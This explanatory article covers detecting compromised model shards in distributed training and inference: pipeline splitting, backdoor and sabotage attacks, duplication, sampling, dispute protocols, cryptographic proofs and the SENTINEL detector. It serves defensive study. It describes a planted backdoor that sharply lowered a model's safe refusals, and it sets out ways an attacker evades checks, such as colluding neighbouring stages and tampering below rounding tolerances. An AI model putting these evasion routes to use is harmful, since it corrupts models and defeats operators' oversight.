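# Detecting a compromised model shard by flagging anomalies across cooperating devices

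## What a model shard is and what a detector must decide

A model shard is the part of an AI model that one device holds and runs while other devices handle the rest. Operators divide models because the largest ones, with hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), do not fit in the memory of a single chip. The devices may be in one data centre, belong to strangers who lend their graphics cards over the internet, or be a phone and a company's server. Each device works on numbers that another device sent, and usually cannot tell on its own whether they are right.

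One bad shard can therefore spoil the output of the whole model. To catch it, a detector measures how far a device's output is from what an honest, healthy device would have sent, and flags the device if the distance exceeds a threshold. The main difficulties are knowing what an honest device would have sent and choosing the threshold. A flag means only that something looks abnormal, and the decision to remove the device, called a ban, is separate.

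### Ways of dividing a model

The models are stacks of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by large matrices of parameters and passes on a new list, called the layer's activations.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model between layers. *MCF* (2026), a paper on running models over very long inputs, describes how this works when a trained model answers questions. Each device stores and runs some of the layers, and small batches of inputs move from device to device. Each device is called a pipeline stage.

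Tensor parallelism splits the computation within a layer across devices. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A. One device multiplies half the columns of X by the matching half of the rows of A, a second device multiplies the other halves, and the layer's output is the sum X₁A₁ + X₂A₂. The devices add their results in an operation called all-reduce, which gives every device the total. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (Amer, Karim and colleagues, 2026) notes that this traffic is so heavy that operators commonly keep tensor parallelism inside one host machine. The addition makes detection harder because a wrong total doesn't show which term was wrong, and every device in the group receives the same wrong total. However, chips inside one machine normally have one owner, so a broken chip is a more likely problem there than a malicious participant.

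Split learning divides a model between a client and a server. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes a plain form in which the client runs the first few layers on its private data and sends the resulting activations to the server. The server runs the remaining layers and, during training, sends back the gradient, which measures how the loss (the model's error) changes with each activation. The server never receives the raw data. In the U-shaped form, the client also keeps the last layers, so the server doesn't receive the final answer either. Shabbir and colleagues list the lack of robust ways to verify the training as one of split learning's weaknesses.

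In federated learning, by contrast, each device holds a full copy of the model, trains it on its own data and sends an update for the whole model to an aggregator, the party that combines the contributions. Because every update has the same shape and describes a change to the same model, the aggregator can compare them and look for outliers. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* that these outlier methods do not carry over directly to a single pipeline, where a stage has nothing comparable to check its input against.

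Large systems mix the methods. If an operator runs several copies of a pipeline and also splits its layers, the number of devices is the number of copies times the number of stages times the number of ways each layer is split. *SENTINEL* (Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a study of pipelines built from untrusted machines, used 16 stages with 8 devices each, or 128 devices in all, for most of its tests. The 8 devices at a stage are replicas that hold the same shard and work on different data. This allows some of the comparison possible in federated learning, but not all of it, because honest replicas with different data send different activations.

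The word "shard" also has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. *BASP* (2026), a paper on training with long texts, describes "fully sharded data parallel" training, in which devices divide up the stored state of the model to save memory. Each device still runs the whole model on its own share of the data, fetching the missing parts as needed. For a detector, this is closer to federated learning than to a pipeline.

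### One input through four stages

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a small Llama model, one of Meta's openly available language models, into four stages of four layers each.

A training text enters at stage 1, which turns it into numbers, runs layers 1 to 4 and sends its activations, h₁, to stage 2. Stage 2 receives h₁ but no text. It runs layers 5 to 8 and sends h₂ to stage 3, which runs layers 9 to 12 and sends h₃ to stage 4. Stage 4 runs the last layers, predicts the next word at each position and compares the predictions with the real text to compute the loss. It then computes how the loss changes with each number in h₃ and sends this activation gradient, g₃, back to stage 3. Stage 3 uses g₃ to adjust its parameters and to compute g₂ for stage 2, and so on back to stage 1. When the model is only answering questions, the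 stages don't compute or send gradients.

So stage 3 receives only h₂ from one side and g₃ from the other. It cannot check h₂ against h₁, because it never received h₁ and does not hold layers 5 to 8. Lu and colleagues give the extreme case of a stage that sends only zeros, and argue that the next stage has no available algorithm to tell whether this is tampering. Taken literally, that seems too strong, since a one-line rule would reject a list of zeros. But the rule works only because everyone knows that zeros are abnormal. To detect a subtler change, the next stage needs some knowledge of what normal traffic looks like, and Lu and colleagues expect real tampering to be much less obvious.

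A stage's limited view does not keep the training data private, either. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) describes an attack in which a hostile stage reconstructs training data from the activations that pass through it. A stage that only eavesdrops still produces correct outputs, so comparing outputs will not catch it.

When h₂ is bad, stage 3 computes correctly on bad input, so h₃ comes out abnormal too. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect. The error can grow as it passes through the layers and cross a detector's threshold only several stages later, in which case the detector flags an honest device. In a pipeline, then, the detector has to find where an error began as well as notice that one exists.

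### Four kinds of compromise

**Hardware faults.** A crashed device is easy to notice because it sends nothing. Lu and colleagues note that Meta had to restart the training of its OPT model more than a hundred times because of hardware failures. A chip that keeps running but produces wrong results without an error message is worse. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count*, a paper from Google, describes extremely rare processor cores whose only symptom is an erroneous computation. A value a million times too large stands out in the traffic, but a slightly wrong one is hard to tell from ordinary variation.

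**Skipped work.** When a system pays devices to participate, a device can skip the computation and send a substitute for the real result. A constant is easy to detect, but a resent old output is harder because it has the right size and general appearance and is wrong only for the current input.

**Sabotage** aims to ruin the training, and the damage usually shows in the loss. In tests by Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues, when devices sent zeros as their activations and nobody checked, the final loss on held-out text was 11.76, compared with 3.82 in a clean run. Ersoy and colleagues note that watching the loss exposes the attack but not necessarily the attacker. With 128 devices, a rising loss does not by itself show which one is responsible.

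A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which ordinary traffic does not contain. Ersoy and colleagues compromised the second of a model's four stages. The loss on held-out text barely changed, but with the trigger present, the share of harmful requests that the model answered safely fell from 80% to 6%, as judged by a second model. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of such requests after a further round of safety training. The experiment used one small model and one main dataset, and Ersoy and colleagues leave countermeasures to future work, but it shows that loss can look normal when a shard is compromised. It did not test whether the stage's activations would have revealed the backdoor. Changed parameters must change the activations somewhat, but so does honest training, so a detector would need a clean reference for that stage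 to tell the two apart.

These kinds are hard to tell apart from the outside. The same list of zeros could come from a lazy participant, a saboteur or a failing memory chip. A detector that works from numbers alone cannot determine motive, which is a good reason to make flagging and banning separate decisions.

### Who watches, and against what

Peers, verifier nodes and aggregators can all watch for anomalies. A peer is another device in the system, either a neighbouring stage or a replica. Peers add little overhead because they are already in the system, but they receive little of the traffic and may themselves be compromised. A verifier node is a trusted machine that relays all messages between two stages. It can compare the outputs of every replica at that point without running any layers itself. An aggregator acts later, when the devices combine their work. It receives parameter updates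 but not the activations behind them, so it can misjudge an honest stage 3 whose update is bad because of a bad activation from stage 2.

The detector also needs a baseline to compare the device against, and there are three options. The device's own past behavior takes the least work to use, but it fails if the device was compromised from the start, and it goes out of date because normal activations change as the model learns. The device's replicas stay current because they change along with the model, but they work on different data, and most of them must be uncompromised. Recomputation provides the strongest baseline. A second device repeats the same calculation on the same input, and the results should match apart from rounding. This requires the second device's work and a reason to trust that device.

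*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines several of these. It pays strangers in digital tokens to train one model together in a pipeline. A checking machine picks a device at random without notifying it, re-runs part of that device's training, and compares the two results by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it ignores their size, so a check that used it alone would pass an output that was ten times too large but otherwise correct.

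IOTA also has a loss-based check. A coordinator sends each training sample along a random path, with one device per layer, and records the path and the final loss. Devices that repeatedly appear on high-loss paths come under suspicion. The published evidence is a toy simulation without a language model. It has 25 simulated devices in five layers, losses averaging 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a 10% higher loss whenever a bad device is on the path. The bad devices stand out clearly, but the assumptions nearly guarantee this, because the 0.45 rise is more than two standard deviations on each affected sample. The check would miss a backdoor like the one above, which hardly changes the loss. Quinque and colleagues left this check out of the first release.

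A third check in IOTA applies when devices on the same layer merge their parameters. Both devices in every pair average the same slice, so each one's work has a duplicate. Quinque and colleagues illustrate this with 50 devices, 10 of them deceptive. When two devices disagree, identifying which one cheated requires comparing results across all pairs. An honest device agrees with the other 39 honest devices and disagrees with the 10 deceptive ones, while a deceptive device disagrees with all 40 honest ones. If 30 of the 50 devices were deceptive and colluded on the same false answer, the 20 honest devices would look like the outliers.

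That is why comparison among replicas rests on an honest majority, the assumption that fewer than half of the devices under comparison are compromised. In a pipeline the assumption has to hold at every stage separately, which is a lot more demanding than holding overall. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for it. With p stages, d replicas at each and devices assigned to stages at random, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the number b of malicious devices satisfies

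b ≤ dp/2 − p·√((d/2)·ln(p/ε)).

With 16 stages, 95% confidence (ε = 0.05) and 100 replicas per stage, the condition tolerates 528 malicious devices out of 1,600, about a third. With 8 replicas per stage, as in the paper's main test, the right-hand side is negative and the condition guarantees nothing. The risk at that size is real, not just a result of slack in the proof. If 32 of 128 devices are malicious and are placed at random, any given stage of 8 has about an 11% chance of getting four or more of them, so on average between one and two of the 16 stages lose their honest majority. The experiments avoid this problem by placing a fixed share of malicious devices, two or three out of eight, at each attacked stage, but a real operator with few replicas could not count on that.

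### Thresholds and the two errors

Whichever measure it uses, the detector scores how far the output lies from the expected one and raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold. A false alarm is a flag on an honest, healthy device, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that the detector flags. A missed compromise is a compromised shard that the detector does not flag. Recall is the share of compromised devices that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged devices that are compromised, which is usually what the operator most wants to know when a flag comes in.

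Honest devices do not all score zero. They work on different data, their chips round differently, and some of them score higher than a careful attacker. When the two groups overlap, no threshold separates them. As an invented example, let honest scores average 0 and compromised scores average 3.6, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, in a fleet of 1,000 devices of which 10 are compromised:

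| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Recall | False flags | True flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 98% | 66 | 9.8 | 13% |
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 90% | 10 | 9.0 | 48% |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 73% | 1.3 | 7.3 | 84% |
| 3.6 | 0.02% | 50% | 0.2 | 5.0 | 97% |

With a higher threshold, the detector flags fewer honest devices but misses more compromised ones. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the operator needs a score on which the two groups overlap less.

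A detector's accuracy can depend heavily on what it compares each device with. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues ran a test in which the compromised devices sent outdated activations. When they compared each device with the current average of its stage, recall was 100% but precision was 23%, so more than three honest devices were flagged for every compromised one. Using a moving average instead, which combines the stage's current and past values, raised precision to 100% without reducing recall.

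The detector in the second row of the table has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, but its precision is only about 48%. It flags 9 of the 10 compromised devices and about 10 of the 990 honest ones, so an operator who bans every flagged device bans more honest participants than attackers. Precision is low because honest devices outnumber compromised ones 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces about as many false flags as correct ones.

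Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of devices that are compromised to begin with. With one compromised device among the 1,000, the same detector's precision drops to about 8%, and with 250 it rises to 97%. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues made 25% to 37.5% of the devices at each attacked stage malicious in their main tests, and defend this as normal practice, citing earlier studies that used between 19% and 47%. Such shares are a fair stress test, but precision measured under them is a poor guide to precision in a fleet where one device in a hundred is compromised. The false-alarm rate is the figure to apply to such a fleet, but papers often do not report it.

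False alarms accumulate over a training run, which may check each device thousands of times. If an honest device has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, it has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 checks (1 − 0.99^100). Over 4,000 checks, it would be flagged about 40 times. A system that banned devices on their first flag would soon ban nearly all the honest ones.

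The usual remedy is to wait for several flags. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues ban a device after five mild violations, or immediately after a severe one, and remove a violation from its record after 100 clean steps. Under the same assumption of independence, an honest device has about a 0.3% chance of five or more flags in 100 checks. That low figure depends heavily on the assumption. A device with an unusual chip or unusual data may score slightly high every time, in which case its false alarms come in a row and the counter does not protect it from a ban.

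Repeated checks help a detector catch a persistent attacker. A test that catches a compromised device only 5% of the time has a more than 99% chance of flagging it at least once in 100 independent checks. But repeated checks take time, and Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random spot checks because some of the attacks they tried damaged training within a few steps.

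## Repeating or proving a shard's work

If a second device repeats a shard's calculation on the same input, the detector doesn't have to estimate what an honest device would have sent. Lu and colleagues proposed this for pipelines in December 2023, in what later became a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2024. They chose repetition because the outlier tests used in federated learning don't suit a single pipeline, and most people who train a model this way can afford only one. Even with several pipelines, an average would be only a rough guide to what a device should send, because activations vary with the training text more than gradients do. A test would also have to run between every pair of neighbouring stages, whereas a federated aggregator receives one contribution per device per round.

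### Duplicating every stage

In the scheme of Lu and colleagues, each stage keeps a copy of the previous stage's layers. In the four-stage Llama model from the previous section, stage 3 holds its own layers, 9 to 12, and a copy of stage 2's layers, 5 to 8. Stage 2 sends both its input, h₁, and its output, h₂. Stage 3 runs h₁ through its copy of layers 5 to 8 and compares the result with h₂. It raises an alert if they don't match, and runs its own layers only after a match.

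An attacker at stage 2 could evade this check by making up an input, running the layers on it correctly and sending stage 3 both the input and the output, which would match but be worthless. To prevent this, stage 1 also sends h₁ directly to stage 3, which checks that it agrees with the version from stage 2. The gradients go through the same procedure in the opposite direction.

An alert at stage 3 has three possible causes: stage 2 may have sent a bad h₂, stage 1 may have sent different versions of h₁ to its two recipients, or stage 3 may have reported a false mismatch. Lu and colleagues then route all traffic through a central server, which they assume no attacker can reach. Because the server forwards h₁, stage 1 can no longer send two versions of it, so a further alert means that either the stage that did the work or the stage that raised the alert is at fault. The scheme doesn't determine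 which. To find out, the server would have to repeat the calculation itself.

The recovery step therefore bypasses both suspects. The server passes h₁ directly to stage 4, and training continues without a restart. This is possible because each layer of a language model has inputs and outputs of the same length, and because models tolerate occasionally losing some layers (a training method called stochastic depth drops layers on purpose). Any layers whose copy or original is in a bypassed stage stay frozen for that step, so that the copies remain identical. In a four-stage model, only stage 4 would learn from such a step. With more stages, less learning is lost, but an attacker who triggers alerts often enough can still keep an honest neighbour out of the training.

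To test the scheme, Lu and colleagues continued training several openly available language models, with 345 million to 7 billion parameters, on a mix of graphics cards. In half the training steps, a compromised stage flipped the sign of every activation it sent. The table gives the resulting perplexity on abstracts of scientific papers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

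| Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 22.6 | 601.9 | 19.3 |
| Bloom, 560 million | 67.2 | 1,682.9 | 22.5 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 35.3 | 185.1 | 19.1 |
| Bloom, 7 billion | 59.1 | 818.4 | 27.9 |

The defended models did better than the ones nobody attacked, which is a reason to doubt the baseline. Lu and colleagues had turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training to stop it memorising its data, because it would have made originals and copies disagree. They suspect that the undisturbed models memorised too much and that skipping layers happened to correct this. A result from an undefended model also supports this explanation. When the attacker instead flipped signs in 30% of steps, the OPT model finished with a perplexity of 24.8 on Wikipedia text, better than the 29.8 it reached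 with no attack.

The table shows that training survives the attack, but perplexity is a poor measure of how well the detector worked. Lu and colleagues don't report how many attacks the check caught or how often it flagged an honest stage. A flipped sign is also about the easiest change to catch by recomputation, since the received list is the exact negative of the expected one.

The scheme depends on its assumption that an attacker controls only one stage in any given step. Two neighbouring stages that collude can defeat it, however many of the others are honest. For example, if the same person runs stages 2 and 3, stage 2 can send a bad h₂, and stage 3, which is supposed to check it, can raise no alert. Stage 3 then runs its own layers correctly on the bad h₂, so when stage 4 repeats that calculation, the results match and it carries on. The direct link from stage 2 to stage 4 doesn't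 help, because stage 2 sends the same bad h₂ over it.

Against a lone attacker, though, duplication could in principle catch the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted, because an honest copy of stage 2's layers would provide the clean reference that the attacked pipeline lacked. Neither team tried this, and it would work only if the copy received clean updates and the comparison was sensitive enough to detect the difference.

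Every middle stage has to run and store two shards instead of one. It also has to send three lists of activations instead of one, because it sends both its input and its output to the next stage, and its output again to the stage after that. This extra traffic is a burden when the devices are on home internet connections. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues later compared their own detector, SENTINEL, with full duplication. Duplication detected every attack but cut the throughput from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. The second figure is exactly half the first, so it may have been calculated rather than measured, but a system that does all the work twice is unlikely to run much faster than that.

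### Checking a sample

Repeating only some of the work reduces the extra computation. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019) describes this approach for training in which a master machine assigns gradient calculations to workers. In each round, the master checks for faults with some fixed probability. If it finds a fault, it assigns more duplicate calculations to identify the worker responsible, then excludes that worker. Checking less often can bring the share of computation that goes into training arbitrarily close to 100%, and the master will still almost surely identify every worker that keeps returning faulty results.

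The attacker may be removed late in training. The 2019 paper argues that this does no harm, because the training method reaches its goal from any starting point and the earlier cheating only changes that starting point. This is hard to accept for a language model, because the backdoor of Ersoy and colleagues largely survived further safety training. Damage done before the attacker's removal can therefore last. When a model is answering questions, no later training can repair the damage, and the wrong answer has already reached the user.

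Zhou, Mohan and colleagues (2025) study that second situation in *An Efficient Distributed Machine Learning Inference Framework with Byzantine Fault Detection*. Several small local devices share the work of running one model, and some of them may have Byzantine faults, meaning they can send anything, by accident or on purpose. Zhou and colleagues add some redundant computation and derive how many inferences (runs of the model on an input) it takes to detect an attack for a given amount of extra work.

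A simple model shows how such a trade-off behaves. Let a be the share of outputs that the compromised device alters, and r the share that the operator rechecks at random. Each inference then exposes the device with probability a·r, and the chance of exposing it at least once in n inferences is 1 − (1 − a·r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of detection the operator needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − a·r).

If the device alters 10% of its outputs and the operator rechecks 5%, a·r is 0.005 and n comes to 598. Other values give the following numbers of inferences:

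| Share of outputs altered | All rechecked | 20% rechecked | 5% rechecked | 1% rechecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 149 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 | 5,990 | 29,956 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,978 | 59,914 | 299,572 |

Along the top row, the number of rechecks hardly changes. It takes about 30 of them to catch this device, whether the operator does them in 29 inferences or spreads them over 2,995. Sampling therefore reduces the checking per inference but not the total needed for a detection. It also lets more altered outputs go out before the device is caught, about 60 over the 598 inferences and about 300 at the 1% rate.

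The table does not apply to an attacker who wants to alter only one answer. At a 5% rate, that answer has a 95% chance of passing unchecked, and there will be no second chance to catch the attacker. Sampling works better against devices that cheat to save work, because they gain little unless they cheat often. A system that pays its participants can also make up for rare checks with heavy penalties. If the system rechecks 5% of outputs and a recheck always catches an altered one, cheating loses money on average when the penalty is more than 19 times the gain from one skipped calculation (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1).

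The device must also be unable to tell which outputs the operator will recheck, or it will compute those correctly and alter the rest. It is safest for the operator to make the random choice after the device has sent its output. The calculation also assumes that whoever repeats the work is honest, and that a recheck always recognises an altered output. The arithmetic itself creates a problem for that last assumption.

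### Why honest machines disagree

Two honest devices can run the same layers on the same input and get different results. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

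Each number in a layer's output is a sum of thousands of products, and chips split such sums among their cores in different ways. The order of addition slightly changes the result, and it can depend on the chip model, the software version and how many requests the chip is handling at once. Later layers can enlarge these differences. When two candidate tokens score almost the same, a tiny difference decides which one the model picks, and the texts from the two runs diverge from there. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this happens even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its highest-scoring token, and even when people run an open model on their own hardware.

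A checker that required identical numbers would therefore flag honest devices constantly. Checkers usually allow a tolerance instead, counting two results as equal if they differ by less than some amount δ. But any tampering smaller than δ then passes too, and δ has to be large enough to cover the honest pair of machines whose results differ most. In a network of mixed home graphics cards, δ may be large enough for an attacker to make sizable changes undetected.

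Small changes can also add up. Rounding errors in training point in roughly random directions, so they partly cancel. If each step adds an error of size ε with a random sign, the total after 1,000 steps is typically around 32ε (√1,000 ≈ 32). An attacker who pushes by ε in the same direction at every step gets up to 1,000ε, though training may correct some of this drift. An operator can look for such a push by averaging the signed differences over many checks, since rounding errors alone should average out near zero. Two different chip models may also disagree in a consistent direction, however, so the operator needs to know what is normal for each pair.

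A tight tolerance also has a drawback, because false alarms accumulate. If rounding causes a false alarm in 1% of rechecks, an honest device has a 26% chance of being flagged at least once over the 30 or so rechecks in the example.

*TOPLOC* (2025) builds the tolerance into a fingerprint. As a model generates text, the provider records a small fingerprint of its internal calculations, which another provider can later use to detect whether someone changed the model or the prompt. *TOPLOC* uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar inputs similar fingerprints, because a single differently rounded digit would completely change an ordinary cryptographic hash. Checking takes only a fraction of the original computation, since the checker already has the finished text and can process it in one pass instead of word by word. Each fingerprint covers one provider's run of a model, so an operator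 would need one from every stage to locate a bad shard.

### Disputes and votes

*Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) removes the tolerance. Its library of mathematical operations fixes the order of additions on every chip, so honest devices agree to the last bit and any disagreement means that at least one result is wrong.

*Verde* is a procedure for finding out which worker's result is wrong. Two or more workers carry out the same job, for example a training run, and keep short digests of their intermediate results. If they finish with the same answer, a referee accepts it. If they differ, the referee compares their digests to find the first training step where they disagree, and then the first operation within that step. The workers agree on that operation's inputs but not its output, so the referee repeats only that operation, say one matrix multiplication, to see which worker got it wrong. If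 each comparison halves the range, the referee can find one step among a million in about 20 comparisons.

This solves the problem that left Lu and colleagues with two suspects, because the referee can do one operation itself. It also relies on a weaker honesty assumption, since one honest worker is enough for the client to get the right result, even if that worker is outnumbered. The method still fails if all the workers on a job collude, because a dispute starts only when workers disagree. The client also still needs all the work done at least twice, so the dispute procedure reduces the referee's work but not the duplication.

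*Verde* treats a job as one program that each worker runs in full. A pipeline could use the same idea by giving every shard to two devices and settling disputes shard by shard.

Nesa is a company building a network that runs models on many people's machines. Its *Consensus-based Distribution Verification (CDV)* describes a design that assigns several nodes to each shard. These nodes all process the same input, and the network compares their outputs. Once enough of them agree, the network passes the agreed result to the next shard. Checking each result before passing it on also prevents the cascading effect, because an error stops at the shard where it arose.

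Majority agreement, however, requires most of a shard's workers to be honest, which is a much stronger condition than requiring one honest worker. Suppose 10% of all nodes are malicious and work together, and the network picks three nodes at random for each of 16 shards. Each shard then has a 2.8% chance of getting at least two malicious nodes, which can outvote the honest one. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 16 shards is 37%. Under a dispute procedure, the attackers would need all three nodes in a shard, and the chance falls to 1.6%.

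Running every shard three times also triples the computation, so Nesa adds random sampling. For each request, it picks a subset of shards to check using a verifiable random function, which produces a random choice and evidence that nobody rigged it. If the outputs in the subset look wrong, the network widens the investigation. The earlier calculations apply here too, so an attacker who strikes only once has a good chance of escaping detection.

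To allow for variation that isn't caused by tampering, Nesa proposes comparing distributions instead of single outputs. The network combines the shards' outputs into a profile of the whole model's behaviour, computes statistics such as the mean and standard deviation, and compares them with a benchmark, using a threshold that adapts to past data. This seems the weakest part of the design. A profile of the combined output can reveal that something has changed but not which shard changed it. Applied to a single shard's activations, the statistics could miss gross tampering. If the activations average about zero, flipping all their signs leaves the mean and standard deviation almost unchanged, yet this attack raised perplexity into the hundreds and thousands in tests by Lu and colleagues. Nesa mentions finer statistics as an option, and these might catch sign flipping, but a backdoor that acts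 on one request in 10,000 would hardly change any of the statistics.

Nesa's plan is plausible, but its description contains formulas and no measured rates of missed compromises or false alarms, so outsiders can't yet judge its accuracy.

### Proving the work instead of repeating it

All of these methods need another machine that holds the shard's parameters, and some reason to trust it. Cryptographic proofs of inference need neither, because whoever ran the model sends the answer with a proof that the recipient can check without having the parameters or repeating the work.

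The obstacle to proofs has been the amount of computation they require, which Nesa gives as its reason for choosing votes instead. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir (2026) write that proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and they propose lighter checks based on sampling. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a research prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as a way for users to confirm which model answered them, since a routing service could substitute a cheaper model and an attacker could tamper with the text on its way to the user.

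FlashProve produces a zkSNARK, a short proof that a calculation was correct that does not reveal the secret numbers in it. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes two phases. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fits only one exact set of parameters. This takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Then, for each request, the provider generates a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the tokens in the reply. If the parameters or the reply have been altered, the provider has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

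Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. On one H100, a high-end Nvidia data-centre chip, the prover handles about 110 tokens a second when it processes 24 requests together and about 17 when it processes one, so a single 1,024-token request takes roughly a minute. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic showing that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model. The recipient downloads a proof of about 19 megabytes and checks it in 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor.

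That is a large improvement, but proving still takes far more GPU time than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead per GPU at about 72 times relative to vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, adds that the baseline is vLLM's processing of prompts. The ratio would be lower against text generation, which takes more GPU time per token because the model can't process all the tokens at once as it does with a prompt.

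Prompt processing is the right baseline for a comparison with recomputation, though, because a checker who already has the finished reply can also process it all at once. On these figures, proving one reply takes as much GPU time as rechecking 72 to 94 replies. An operator who proved one reply in a hundred would use nearly as much GPU time as one who rechecked all of them. With a proof, however, the recipient needs neither the parameters nor an expensive chip, and doesn't have to trust a second operator.

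FlashProve's guarantee covers only a version of the model that computes with whole numbers, which avoids the rounding described above, and that always picks the highest-scoring token. Providers normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic. Ticong reports that the researchers compared 192 stored floating-point replies with the whole-number version, and none matched its top choice at every position. They scored these replies without running the full proof. A strict check would therefore have failed a provider who honestly served the right model in the ordinary way on every one of these replies. FlashProve also has a looser policy that accepts some deviation from the top choice, but the assurance then depends on how much deviation the policy allows.

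Some of the other limits may go away with more engineering. The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens and only mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. Its security proofs, which the team checked with the proof assistant Lean, apply to a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier that people would use has no such guarantee, although Pogorelec notes the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. A proof also covers only the tokens the verifier selects. The main benchmark checked a single token per request, but checking every token of the reply did not measurably change the speed.

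More engineering will not enable proofs to detect a model that was compromised before the provider committed to it. If a hostile stage planted a backdoor during training, the fingerprint covers the backdoored parameters, and every proof will pass. Recomputation also misses the backdoor when the second device holds a copy of the same parameters. FlashProve could not have protected the training run either, because training changes the parameters at every step and each new set would need its own 39 minutes of preparation.

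FlashProve also can't identify a failed shard. Its proof covers the whole path from the prompt to the reply. One prover with access to all the parameters generates the proof afterward, loading the parameters from memory onto a single chip a few layers at a time. If a device in a sharded system corrupted the reply, the provider would find that the reply has no valid proof, but not which device was at fault. In principle, each stage could commit to its own layers and prove its own step, so that a missing proof pointed to one device, but FlashProve doesn't work that way. An operator who wants to find the bad shard already has the parameters. If the operator also has a record of what each stage sent, they can run the request again layer by layer and compare each stage's output with that record, for about a hundredth of the price of the proof.

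## Sentinel: monitoring the signals between pipeline stages

Rerunning a request layer by layer can locate a bad shard, but it requires doing the work twice. Sentinel, a detector that Pluralis Research published in March 2026, avoids the duplicated computation that Lu and colleagues rely on. It compares what each device sends with a running average of what the stage's replicas have been sending, and flags devices that stray too far from the usual pattern. However, Sentinel can detect only whether an output looks ordinary, not whether it is correct for the input the device received.

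Pluralis has reason to want such a detector because it trains models on other people's machines. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes training runs in which each device hosts one pipeline stage and several devices replicate each stage. The devices include home graphics cards and rented cloud machines. In September 2026, one of these runs trained the model Pluralis-13B on 62.4 billion tokens.

### Verifier nodes

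Sentinel places a verifier node between each pair of neighbouring stages, so devices never send their results directly to each other. In the main tests by Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues, each of the 16 stages held one layer of a Llama model with about 0.6 billion parameters. At every training step, a device processed 12 texts of 1,024 tokens and sent on 1,024 numbers per token, or about 12.6 million numbers. The verifier received these numbers from each of a stage's eight replicas, checked them and passed each replica's output to the next device in its pipeline. It did the same with the activation gradients during the backward pass.

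A verifier runs no layers, so it doesn't need a graphics card. SWARM, an existing system for training over the internet, already uses machines called trainer nodes to carry data between stages, and Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues run their checks on those nodes. At the Amazon prices they quote, a machine with a suitable graphics card costs $1.21 an hour and a trainer node costs $0.15. With 32 trainer nodes for 128 devices, as in their SWARM test, the trainer nodes would add about 3% to the bill.

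The verifiers must be honest, since a compromised one could let bad outputs through or get honest devices banned. The devices running the first layer and the last two layers must be honest too. The first layer handles the training text, which a hostile device could poison, and the last layers handle the words the model should have predicted. In the main tests, this leaves 13 of the 16 stages open to outsiders.

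Sentinel also doesn't check the step in which the replicas of a stage average their parameter updates, so a device could send correct activations and still submit a false update. The team leaves that problem to the robust averaging methods of federated learning, which can run alongside Sentinel.

### The moving average

For each stage, the verifier keeps an exponential moving average of the activations:

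mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·āₜ.

Here āₜ is the mean of the activations that the stage's unflagged replicas sent at step t, and mₜ is the updated average. Both are lists as long as a device's output, and the verifier averages them position by position. It keeps a second average for the activation gradients. The constant β sets how slowly the average changes. After some validation runs, Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues chose 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. At 0.9, the latest step contributes 10% of the average and the last ten steps together contribute 65%.

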